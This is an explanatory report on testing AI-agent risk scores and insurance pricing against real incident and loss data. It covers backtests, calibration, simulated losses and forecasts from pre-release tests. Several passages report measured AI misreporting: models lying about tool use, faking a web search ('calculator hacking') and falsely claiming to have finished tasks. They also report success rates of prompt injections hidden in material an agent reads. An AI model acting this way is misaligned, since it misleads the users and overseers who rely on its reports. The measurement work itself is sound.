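# Validating AI deployment risk scores against real incident and loss data

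## What a risk score claims and how the claim can be tested

A deployment risk score is a number or grade that estimates how much harm or loss a particular use of an AI system is likely to cause. Insurers, auditors and companies have begun to produce such scores for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a given goal with little or no human approval of each step. Validating a score means comparing it with the harm that followed. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe data on what AI incidents cost as scarce but growing quickly.

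A retailer might want insurance for an AI agent that answers customers and issues refunds. The underwriter, who decides whether the insurer takes on the risk and on what terms, has no loss history for this agent and has to rely on tests. Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for turning test results into a price. It multiplies the probability of a costly failure by the cost of such a failure and the amount of use, then adjusts the result for the system's design, its sector and accumulation risk, which is the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. Dividing the adjusted figure by one minus the profit margin gives the premium.

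In an invented example, the agent will handle 400,000 conversations in a year, the tests suggest one costly failure per 100,000 conversations, and a failure costs $5,000 on average, so the underwriter expects $20,000 of losses. The underwriter multiplies this by 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.2 for the sector and 1.1 for accumulation risk, which gives $23,760. A profit margin of 10% of the premium brings the premium to $26,400. Because the terms are multiplied together, if the tests reveal only half of the failures that customers will meet, the premium will be half of what it should be. The formula also leaves out the insurer's expenses, which *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), an actuarial textbook, treats as a separate part of any premium.

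Insurers already work in roughly this way. ElevenLabs, whose voice agents do customer support and sales, announced insurance for its agents after they went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The tests were part of a certification run by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and gave the insurers the risk profile they wanted. The announcement doesn't include a score or a price.

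### Who produces scores and who acts on them

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC would offer a standard for agents, audits against it, and liability cover priced by how safe the system is. Armilla, which Lloyd's lists in *Armilla AI* as dedicated solely to AI liability insurance, assesses systems and underwrites them on behalf of insurers. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works at AIUC, argue that insurers have better reasons than auditors to assess risk honestly, since insurers pay when the assessment is wrong. This is a fair point about whoever carries the loss, but it is weaker for a firm that assesses the risk and passes most of it to another company. A firm that sells certificates also has an obvious interest in finding that certificates predict losses.

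Insurers first use a risk score to decide whether to offer cover. Werner and Modlin describe guidelines under which an underwriter accepts an application, declines it or refers it to someone more senior. Insurers then use the score to set the price. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. A company may also use a score internally to decide which agents to release and how many of their actions a person should approve. The amount of human approval also matters to insurers. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports a warning from the broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective.

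### From a bad refund to an expected loss

Suppose the retailer's agent approves a refund of $9,000 on a $90 order. If a clerk stops the payment, the event is a near miss, a failure that someone caught or that by luck did no harm. If the money is paid and never recovered, the event is an incident, in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The loss is the incident's cost in money, no matter who bears it, and here it is $8,910. A claim is a demand for payment under an insurance policy, and the retailer may never make one.

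In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) draw the same line for the OECD. An "AI incident" requires actual harm, while near misses are "AI hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The harms they list range from injury and property damage to human rights violations, so an event can be an incident even if nobody can put a monetary value on the harm. Actuaries use "loss" far more narrowly. Werner and Modlin use it only for what the insurer pays or owes under the policy, and "insured loss" is a safer name for that amount.

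Counting events is of little use without exposure, the amount of activity that could have produced a loss. For agents the unit might be a task, a conversation or a deployment-year (one agent in use for one year). Frequency is the number of incidents or claims per unit of exposure, and severity is what each one costs. Together they give the central quantity in pricing:

expected loss = frequency × average severity × exposure

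In Werner and Modlin's example, 2,000,000 units of exposure produce 100,000 claims and $300 million of insured losses. Frequency is therefore 5% and average severity is $3,000. Multiplying exposure, frequency and average severity together gives the $300 million.

The premium is the price the policyholder pays for cover. The deductible is the part of a covered loss the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay under the policy. The loss ratio is insured losses divided by premiums, so if the customers in the textbook example pay $400 million in premiums, the loss ratio is 75%.

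### A ranking, a level and a tail

People read three different predictions into a risk score, often without separating them.

A ranking means only that deployment A is riskier than deployment B. Many insurance scores can only rank risks until someone adds loss data. The Insurance Services Office, which supplies rating systems to US insurers, grades communities' fire protection on a scale from 0 to 105.5 points, and Trout and colleagues imagine a similar composite score for AI agents. Such points rank communities but don't give the probability of a fire. To test a ranking, an analyst needs outcomes for deployments with different scores over the same period, adjusted for how heavily each was used. Missing incidents don't change the order if the same share, say half, is missing at every score. They can distort it if the share depends on the score, for instance because well-run companies both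 score better and log more of their failures (a form of reporting bias).

A risk score may predict a level of risk, such as "2% of these deployments will have a claim within a year". Testing that prediction requires complete counts of the claims and of the deployments, including those without a claim. An insurer has both counts for its own customers, but a public list of incidents provides neither. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw incident count depends on the rate of harm per unit of exposure, the amount of use and people's readiness to report, so a rise in the count could come from any of them.

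Sample size also limits how precisely a claimed rate can be tested. At a rate of 2%, the expected number of claims over 1,000 deployment-years is 20, but if claims are independent, the total will vary by chance between about 11 and 29 in 95% of such samples. A sample of that size can distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 4%, but not reliably from one of 2.5%.

A tail prediction concerns rare, very large losses. An example is "a loss above $10 million is a 1-in-200-year event", meaning it has a 0.5% chance of happening in any given year. Insurers care about this figure because, as Trout and colleagues note, capital rules typically require them to hold enough to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. Past losses are a weak check on such a prediction. If it is right, the chance of seeing no such loss in 20 years is 90%. If the true figure is 1 in 50, making the loss four times as likely, that chance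 is still 67%. At a true rate of 1 in 200, an observer would need about 600 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such loss.

Observing many deployments for a short time can substitute for observing a few for many years. Nuclear insurers estimated the frequency of serious reactor incidents at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, and a later study cited by Trout and colleagues found this to be the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period gave an estimate of 1 in 20,000, which was too low. But pooling works only to the extent that deployments fail independently, and AI agents may not. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80% of deployments use models from three providers, so one defective model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders in the same week. For losses of that kind, 1,000 deployments observed for one year are closer to one observation than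 to 1,000. The prediction must also state whose losses it covers. If each of 1,000 deployments has a 0.5% chance each year of a loss above $10 million, their insurer should expect an average of five such losses a year.

### Testing a score on 1,000 deployments

Suppose an insurer scores 1,000 deployments before the year begins, sorts them by score into five bands of 200, and predicts the share of each band that will have a claim. No deployment has more than one claim. At the end of the year, the insurer counts the deployments in each band that had one.

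| Score band | Predicted claim rate | Expected claims | Observed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 0.5% | 1 | 2 |
| Safer | 1% | 2 | 4 |
| Middle | 2% | 4 | 8 |
| Riskier | 4% | 8 | 16 |
| Riskiest | 8% | 16 | 32 |
| All | 3.1% | 31 | 62 |

Discrimination is how well a score ranks riskier deployments above safer ones, and here it is good. Claims rise with each riskier band, and the riskiest fifth of deployments accounts for just over half of all claims, as predicted. Calibration is how closely predicted rates or losses match those observed, and here it is poor. Every band had twice as many claims as predicted. In the safest band, this could be chance, because when one claim is expected, two or more occur about a quarter of the time. But if the predictions were right and claims were independent, the total across all bands would fall between about 20 and 42 in 95% of years, and the actual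 total was 62.

If a score predicts incidents at half their actual rate, an insurer that used it to set premiums for a loss ratio of 60% would end the year at 120%, assuming that the average claim cost what it expected. This calibration error is easy to correct, because doubling every predicted rate removes it without changing the ranking.

Now suppose that 31 claims occur, as predicted, but that they fall 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7 across the bands, from safest to riskiest. The score then barely distinguishes risky customers from safe ones, and multiplying every prediction by the same number cannot fix this. Prices based on the score also cause adverse selection. Customers in the riskiest band pay for 16 claims and make only 7, so they have good reason to leave. Those in the safest band stay because they pay for one claim and make six.

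Either comparison is a backtest, which compares what happened in a period with predictions made without that period's data. If an analyst adjusts the score's weights to fit this year's claims, a good fit to those same claims doesn't test the score. Agents are harder to backtest because a deployment can change while its score stays the same. Trout and colleagues put the doubling time for the length of task that agents can complete alone at roughly four months, and policyholders change their agents between renewals. The backtest record must therefore show which version of the agent received the score and when that version went out of use.

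The table also gives no information about rare, very large losses, because it shows only the number of claims. It would look the same if one of the 62 claims had cost $12 million.

### Why incidents and insured losses come apart

A score may predict incidents very well and insured losses badly, because the terms of the insurance policy determine which incidents lead to a payment. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reposted Financial Times article, describes a policy that pays only if an AI tool performs worse than the insurer initially expected, for example if its share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. An agent that is right 85% of the time all year makes more mistakes than one that starts at 95% and slips to 85% in the summer, so any sensible score of incidents would rank the first as riskier. Yet only the second could lead to a payment.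 After a tribunal ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its chatbot had made up, Armilla said its policy would have covered the loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected.

For insurance to pay, someone also has to demand the money. Michael Giuliano of the risk firm McGill and Partners told GARP, an association of risk managers, that under typical errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services, a customer would have to sue the technology provider to trigger the cover. Few people will sue over a small loss, such as a wrong answer that cost them $40.

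Deductibles and limits then determine how much of the remaining losses the insurer pays. If the retailer's policy has a deductible of $10,000 per claim, a hundred errors that cost $500 each add up to $50,000 of losses but no insured loss, while a single $50,000 error produces an insured loss of $40,000. Limits cap what the insurer pays for large losses. A broker at Lockton told the Financial Times that a general policy covering up to $5 million might allow only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities. Under such a policy, the insurer would pay the same amount for the $50,000 error as for a $5 million disaster.

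Exclusions can remove whole classes of incident. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, but concede that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell such a fault from a mistake in the customer's configuration. Under silent coverage, an older policy that neither names nor excludes AI may pay for an agent's error, but the payment may be recorded as an ordinary liability claim that no analyst connects with the score.

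The gap can be wide in cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers only 28% of the losses from an average breach at a business with cyber cover, and between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the whole economy. The gap is even wider when losses are checked early. Werner and Modlin distinguish reported losses from ultimate losses, which also include claims not yet reported and later increases in the cost of known claims, and the two totals can differ for years. An insurer that ran its backtest on the last day of the policy year would probably count too few claims, so a score that had predicted too few would look better calibrated than it was.

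## How agent risk scores are built and tested on simulated losses

Backtesting a risk score requires claims data, and insurers have very little of it for AI agents. Designers have therefore built scores from test results and expert judgement, and some have tested the finished score on losses they simulated themselves. Such a test can expose a bad formula, but it can't show that the score predicts real losses from agents.

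### Filling in the pricing formula

Trout and colleagues propose a premium formula that starts from how often the agent fails, what a failure costs and how much the customer uses the agent. The probability of failure comes from performance evaluations, in which testers run the agent on tasks like those it will meet in use, without trying to trick it, and count the failures. The result resembles an actuary's frequency table but is based on simulated use instead of past claims. It also describes the current version of one agent, whereas an industry average would combine agents with very different safeguards. The formula assumes that test failures predict failures in use.

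Insurers can estimate severity from the cost of similar human errors, since a data breach costs much the same whoever caused it. They can also use red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent do as much damage as possible. Trout and colleagues say that this bounds the upper end of severity, but the true worst case may be worse than anything the testers provoked. The formula also needs an average cost, which a worst case doesn't provide. A red team might learn that it can get the retailer's agent to issue a $9,000 refund, but not whether a typical bad refund costs $50 or $5,000. Public incident databases rarely if ever give exact dollar costs, so they can't provide the average either.

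Exposure is the easiest of the three numbers to measure. Insurers usually estimate it from company size or revenue, but Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure use directly, for example by counting calls to the model, much as some car insurers record how their customers drive.

The proposal includes no example price calculations and no comparison with losses. Its lead author works at AIUC, an underwriting company that would benefit if insurers accepted test results in place of claims data.

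### From an agent's log to an insured loss

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) quantifies every step. It prices an episode, which combines a customer, a task and a trace (the log of what the agent did). The customer matters because the same command can be harmless in a test system and ruinous in a bank.

Software first sorts each action in the trace into a class, such as read, write, financial or delete. Fixed rules then rate the action's irreversibility, its blast radius (how much it could affect), its uncertainty, its timing and its attribution (how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss). The ratings combine as follows:

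action score = irreversibility × weighted sum of the other four ratings

Irreversibility is 0 for reading a file, 0.10 for changing a file that has a version history, 0.90 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. The rest of the score is multiplied by irreversibility, so an agent that only reads files scores zero however many it reads. The trace score gives 60% weight to the average action score and 40% to the average of the worst fifth of actions, so that one dangerous step still raises the score noticeably when most steps are harmless.

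In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs some code that handles dates and then runs an update on a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the code edit scores 0.081 and the database update scores 0.621. The average is 0.070 and the trace score is 0.290. An S-shaped curve converts this into a probability:

claim probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6 × trace score))

The resulting probability is 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and charges for large losses and administration bring the premium to $12,324. The probability depends a good deal on how the tail is defined. The example counts only the worst action, although the worst fifth of ten actions is two. Counting two lowers the probability to about 13%.

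The policy terms then turn the loss into an insured loss:

expected insured loss = claim probability × attribution discount × insurer's share × average payment after deductible and limit

Under the paper's default terms, a coding customer with $35,000 of assets at risk has a deductible of $1,750 and a limit of $28,000. If a failure cost $29,200, the payment would be $27,450 before the attribution discount and the customer's own share.

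### When the designers also write the losses

Xu and colleagues tested their prices on 25,000 synthetic episodes. They compared one flat price for every user of a product with a price that accounted for the customer, the task and the trace. The average gap between price and expected loss fell from $17,700 with the flat price to $569 with the adjusted one.

Part of that improvement has little to do with traces, because a price that used only the customer and the task also beat the flat price. In the simulation, an average financial task has about $75,000 of expected claims and an average document task about $300, so any single price will be far off for at least one of them.

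The more serious problem is that the simulator bases both the ratings in the trace and the losses on the same hidden number. It gives each episode a hidden probability of failure and generates the ratings mostly by adding a little random noise to that probability. It then multiplies the same probability by an average cost for the type of task to get the "true" loss that the price has to match. The score can therefore recover the hidden probability from the trace. Xu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.948 between estimated and hidden probabilities, where 1 would mean an identical order, but that figure largely reflects how little noise they added.

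Suppose the designers of another score believe that deletions are ten times as dangerous as edits, and build this belief into both the score and the simulator. The score will perform very well on the simulated losses, even if real companies restore deleted files from backups within minutes and lose large sums to bad edits. When loss labels come from the designers' own rules, agreement between the score and the labels shows that the score is consistent with those rules, but not that it predicts real losses accurately.

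Xu and colleagues also priced 1,000 traces from SWE-smith, a collection of logs from coding agents. The actions in these logs are real, but rules still supplied the customers and the dollar amounts. For coding customers, the average error fell from $4,067 to $271, even though the researchers had calibrated the price on other types of customer. On the same traces, reviewing risky actions before they ran cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, but the rules also set how much loss a review prevents.

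An expert audit of 300 of these traces gives the labels some independent support. A second expert left 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. However, this expert saw the labels already filled in, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at it independently. The reasoning behind the loss received a full "yes" in only 53.7% of cases and a "partial" in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't confirm the size of the losses.

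Other work has similar problems. The simulation in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) multiplies agents' losses on tasks by 3.35 to estimate companies' balance-sheet losses, and its sensitivity analysis varies this factor only from 3.00 to 3.70. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) ranks past incidents by their relevance to a new product, using a model trained on relevance ratings from the language model GPT-4o. In the main test, a language model judged the results better than a generic baseline's in 86.2% of comparisons. Tang and colleagues checked a sample of these judgements against human ones, but did not check whether the products later had similar incidents.

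Xu and colleagues defend their use of assumed costs by arguing that closed claims (those settled for a final amount) don't yet exist for AI agents in any systematic form, and that insurers covering cyber attacks, terrorism and pandemics also had to start with scenarios. They add that anyone can inspect and replace the rules, and that an insurer with real claims could use those instead of the assumed costs. They intend the results to show which pricing policies do better, not to provide final rates.

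The reply is a reasonable defence of starting this way, and inspection does turn up faults. For example, the paper's algorithm gives later actions a higher timing rating, while its table of rules says that earlier irreversible actions should weigh more. But the $569 figure still doesn't measure accuracy, and even the ranking of policies rests on an assumption. Xu and colleagues prove that, under ideal estimation, information about customers and traces reduces squared pricing error exactly when episodes involving the same product differ in expected claim cost. The simulation was designed so that they differ, but nobody yet knows how much they differ in actual claims, or whether these ratings capture the difference. The researchers also varied costs, review expenses and action classes 500 times within set limits, which tests for moderate errors in the rules but not for rules that are fundamentally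 wrong.

Simulated losses are better at ruling out premium formulas than at confirming them. If a formula loses money even under simulated conditions that favour it, an insurer can reject it without waiting for real claims. A separate simulation used risk scores that the paper describes as "correlated with ground truth by construction". Premiums with an extra charge for large losses still covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of runs. More than tripling that charge raised the figure to 79.8%.

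### A test on 5,000 real outcomes

Xu and colleagues ran one test on outcomes that their rules hadn't produced. They used 5,000 SWE-smith traces to test whether the score separated failed tasks from successful ones, measured by AUC ("area under the curve"). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed trace gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

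The score reached 0.637, compared with 0.676 for a neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls and 0.658 for a simpler model based only on which tools the agent used. Xu and colleagues point out that their score achieves 78% of the neural network's improvement over chance and that a customer or claims adjuster can still inspect it. That may be a good trade for an insurer, but 0.637 is still a weak ranking, because the score puts the wrong trace first in more than a third of pairs.

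The trace score alone reached an AUC of only 0.548, achieving about 27% of the neural network's improvement over chance. The S-shaped curve that turns the score into a probability can't explain the rise to 0.637, whatever values its two adjustable constants take. The curve always rises, so it leaves the order of the traces unchanged, and AUC depends only on that order. Something else must have raised the figure, and the paper doesn't explain what.

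A failed task is also not the same as a loss. A coding agent that gives up without changing anything has failed but done no damage, while one that completes its task may delete a database along the way. This is why Xu and colleagues call task failure a proxy. In a small trial on customer-service tasks, they found that the link between busier traces and failure could reverse, because agents sometimes failed when company policy stopped them from acting. A busier trace from an agent like the retailer's might therefore mean a lower chance of failure.

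### Separating failure from harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, build the distinction between failure and harm into their formula:

expected loss = probability of failure × probability of harm given failure × average severity of harm

The middle term depends on how much the system does on its own. The clerk who stops the $9,000 refund lowers that term without making the agent more accurate.

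Suppose a lender uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and a harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of failures get past the lender's controls, the expected loss is $1,275 per application. If human reviewers reduce that share to 15%, the expected loss falls to $225. This saves $1,050,000 a month before subtracting the reviewers' assumed cost of $100,000. These inputs are illustrative, so the example shows how the formula works but doesn't estimate the actual value of human review.

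The formula makes the strong assumption that automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this may be untrue, since a company might test a highly automated system more carefully. They also equate the probability of harm with the probability that the system carries out a faulty output, which is another strong assumption because many such outputs do no harm. For example, a customer can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer.

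Their main case study is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 0.9 probability that failure leads to harm, then solve for the probability of failure and get about 98% per release. The known loss determined this answer, so the case doesn't test the method. The calculation also treats one disaster as the average result, which, taken literally, would mean that almost every release went wrong. The claim that better oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million also assumes that only 15% of failures would then have led to harm.

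Srivastava and Sah leave validation to future work, but their framework has the practical advantage that an analyst can check each term separately. If a score puts the failure rate at twice its true value and the chance of harm at half its true value, the two errors happen to cancel and the expected loss is correct. The expected loss becomes wrong only when the company changes its controls, but logs of near misses would reveal the errors sooner.

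### Incident counts and chosen weights

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, score 29 types of weakness in AI systems. One is prompt injection, in which someone feeds a system text that makes it follow the wrong instructions. The researchers sorted more than 1,200 events from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, into these types. The types with the most incidents get the highest likelihood rating, up to 5. The researchers then rate impact, also up to 5, and convert the product of the two into a number between 0 and 1:

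severity = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact ÷ 25)

This number makes up 35% of the final score. The rest comes from ratings of the deployment, with 15% each for the sensitivity of the setting, the level of regulation and the risk left after safeguards, and 10% each for technical and public exposure. Muhammad and colleagues based the likelihood ratings on incident counts, but they chose the weights by judgement rather than fitting them to losses.

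Under these weights, a general-purpose chatbot's deployment ratings alone contribute 0.438, so even a weakness with zero likelihood gets that score. A formula for expected loss would give it zero. The highest possible score for such a chatbot is 0.770, and the "critical" tier starts at 0.85, so none of its weaknesses can be rated critical.

Another problem is that the likelihood ratings don't account for exposure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses similar material more cautiously. It sorts 451 records by how the agent failed and describes the categories as a searchable index, not an estimate of real-world risk.

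CORTEX also includes a simulation, but it simulates scores, not losses. The software redraws each rating at random from a range around its original value and recalculates the score. For discriminatory outcomes, the original score is 0.770 and the 90th percentile of the simulated scores is 0.783. Muhammad and colleagues present this as information about tail risk, but the spread depends on the ranges they chose. They also report that lowering the rating for remaining risk from 0.60 to 0.55 raised a score by 0.02 to 0.03 in many runs. This contradicts their formula, since under their weights the change should reduce the score by 0.0075. They acknowledge that incidents are underreported and that the impact ratings rely heavily on expert judgement.

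The security organisation OWASP intends its score for weaknesses in agents to help companies decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

### What an analyst could check today

Several parts of these scores need no insurance claims to test.

| Score | Part to check | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Trout and colleagues | Amount of use | Compare the insurer's estimate with the model provider's usage records |
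| Xu and colleagues | Action classes and irreversibility | Ask experts to rate actions without seeing the rules' answers, then try to undo the actions on a copy of the system |
| Srivastava and Sah | Share of failures that get past controls | Plant known errors and count how many the controls stop |
| Muhammad and colleagues | Sorting of incidents | Ask a second team to sort the same incidents independently |

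The irreversibility check would need a large sample. Only 0.8% of agents' actions appear to be irreversible, according to research by the AI developer Anthropic, as summarised by the software company Cosmic. A random sample of 1,000 actions would therefore contain about eight irreversible ones, too few to learn much about the actions that affect the score most.

None of the checks in the table test the claim probabilities or the dollar amounts. To test them, an insurer would have to match claims to the logs of the agents that caused them, and also keep the logs of agents that caused no claims.

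## Tests before release compared with behaviour in use

A score built on test results rests on the assumption that an agent will fail as often in real use as in testing. Suppose the retailer's agent issues one wrong refund in 10,000 test tasks. If real tasks resemble the test tasks, the retailer should expect about 100 wrong refunds per million tasks. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on a single event, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 557 per million. Even an agent that passed all 10,000 tests could plausibly have a true failure rate of 300 per million.

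A larger test narrows the uncertainty interval, but only a comparison with real use can show whether the test tasks are like the tasks the system handles in use. Few researchers have data from both testing and real use.

### A forecast checked against 700,000 conversations

OpenAI has compared forecasts made before release with behaviour in use, at least for its chatbot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used another model to label the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with a given label was the forecast. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, the researchers labelled about 700,000 real conversations in the same way.

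The team registered forecasts before the release, then improved its method and replaced them afterwards. It did so before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes, so the comparison is still a fair backtest. These are five of the 20 results, in bad replies per 100,000:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
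| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low, the largest error among the 20 forecasts.

The method was good at predicting whether rates would rise or fall. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecast had the direction right in 12, and OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in seven. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but last year's rates would also correlate strongly with this year's, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always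 far more common than others.

Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An insurer most needs forecasts for these categories, because past rates are a poor guide to them, but it can't tell beforehand which categories they will be.

The large errors came mainly from differences between the test setup and the live product. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked, and the large errors remained. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

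Failure rates on difficult test prompts can't be used directly as estimates of failure rates in real use. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in 5.7% of difficult tests for such content but in 0.039% of real replies, a 146-fold difference. Researchers tried to estimate real rates from such test results using data from earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, they estimated 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

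### What a provider's logs can show

A model provider's logs include uneventful conversations as well as bad ones, so they can be used to calculate true rates. They are probably the best available evidence of how often a model misbehaves, but they have gaps that matter to an insurer. The ChatGPT comparison left out traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, which companies use to build their own products and where an agent like the retailer's would normally run.

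The same grading model also labelled both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of all lies about tools in both, the forecast still looks well calibrated. The rate being predicted isn't fixed either. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from that model to the next, though OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during that time.

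### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this problem by measuring probabilities instead of counting failures. A prompt that gets a harmless answer on one try may get a harmful one in 1 of 10,000 tries. The researchers estimate this probability for each test prompt, then project how high it will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

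In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts gives the harmful answer with probability 10^−4, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^−3. The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, which is three quarters of its size. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be −2.25 at 10,000 prompts and −1.69 at 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 prompts would give the harmful answer about 2% of the time. The actual method fits the trend to the ten most dangerous test prompts instead of two points.

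When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help decide whether to release a model, but too coarse for setting an insurance premium, since a forecast of 100 failures would be compatible with anything from 10 to 1,000. The simulated deployment was a larger batch of prompts from the same generator, so the experiment tested only extrapolation to a greater number of prompts.

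Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. They alter the model so that it gives such answers more readily, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 10 times in 10,000 tries, and each of those answers was 1,000 times less likely from the original. Testers can then estimate the original's rate at about one in a million using 10,000 samples.

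Realistic examples of rare failures remain hard to find. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods that search for them. In its tests, no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling until the behaviour appears and then training the model on those samples. This baseline helps little if the behaviour almost never appears.

### A different mix of tasks

Suppose only refund requests can go wrong, and they make up 500 of the 10,000 test tasks. One failure in the test then means a rate of 1 in 500 refunds. If refunds are 20% of the retailer's real traffic instead of 5%, a million tasks will include 200,000 refunds and about 400 failures, four times the 100 estimated from the overall test rate. An analyst can correct for this by weighting each type of task by its share of real use, provided the test covers every type.

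Behaviour in tests before release often doesn't match behaviour in use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the OpenAI forecasts with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the predicted rates were within about a factor of three of those in ChatGPT, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But old chats contain little of the work that agents now do, and for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

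The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

When the tasks change, rankings seem to hold up better than scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) covers eight benchmarks, and in one comparison the rank correlation stayed above 0.90 while the predicted scores were a worse fit than guessing the average. But rankings can also change, as Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which describes a contest between 149 teams building agents for industrial maintenance. For the 20 teams ranked on planning, the rank correlation between the public tasks and a hidden set was 0.69, and scores fell by an average of 11.3 points. For the 13 teams ranked on execution, the correlation was −0.13, but with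 so few teams the true figure could lie anywhere between −0.64 and 0.45. Both papers compare one test with another, and predicting results on another test is easier than predicting behaviour in real use.

### Customers who don't follow the script

Tests of customer-service agents usually have a language model play the customer. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks on which the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%, then had people play the customer. The agent's success rate with participants in the United States was 45.2%, only 4.8 percentage points lower, but the gap between simulated and human customers at each level of difficulty averaged 15.1 points.

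The agent succeeded with 30.8% of real customers on tasks that it had never completed for a simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks that it had completed for simulated customers 60% of the time. Luck probably explains some of the first gap, from 0% to 30.8%. The researchers had picked tasks that failed in all five runs, and a few of those would have succeeded on a sixth run with any customer.

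The agent also succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Two retailers could therefore deploy the same agent, with the same test score, and have different failure rates because their customers differ.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave their details up front and rarely objected to mistakes, which the researchers call an "easy mode". The effect on success rates depended on the simulator. With GPT-4o as the customer, the average gap from real people was 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points between separate groups of people. With HumanLike-7B, a model trained to behave more like a person, the gap was 22 points.

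The participants in both studies were acting out instructions, whereas real customers have their own money at stake and learn what works. Suppose one discovers that reporting an empty parcel can get a refund from the retailer's agent, and 2,000 people copy the trick with a 25% success rate. Without any change to the agent, that adds 500 wrong refunds to the 100 in the original estimate.

Attackers are more likely to succeed if they repeat an attack, even if they learn nothing from earlier attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, covers attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. The estimated chance that an attack would work at least once in 15 attempts was 8.5%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, a single attempt would succeed about 0.6% of the time, so a test that tried each attack once would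 show a success rate about 14 times lower.

### Models that recognise a test

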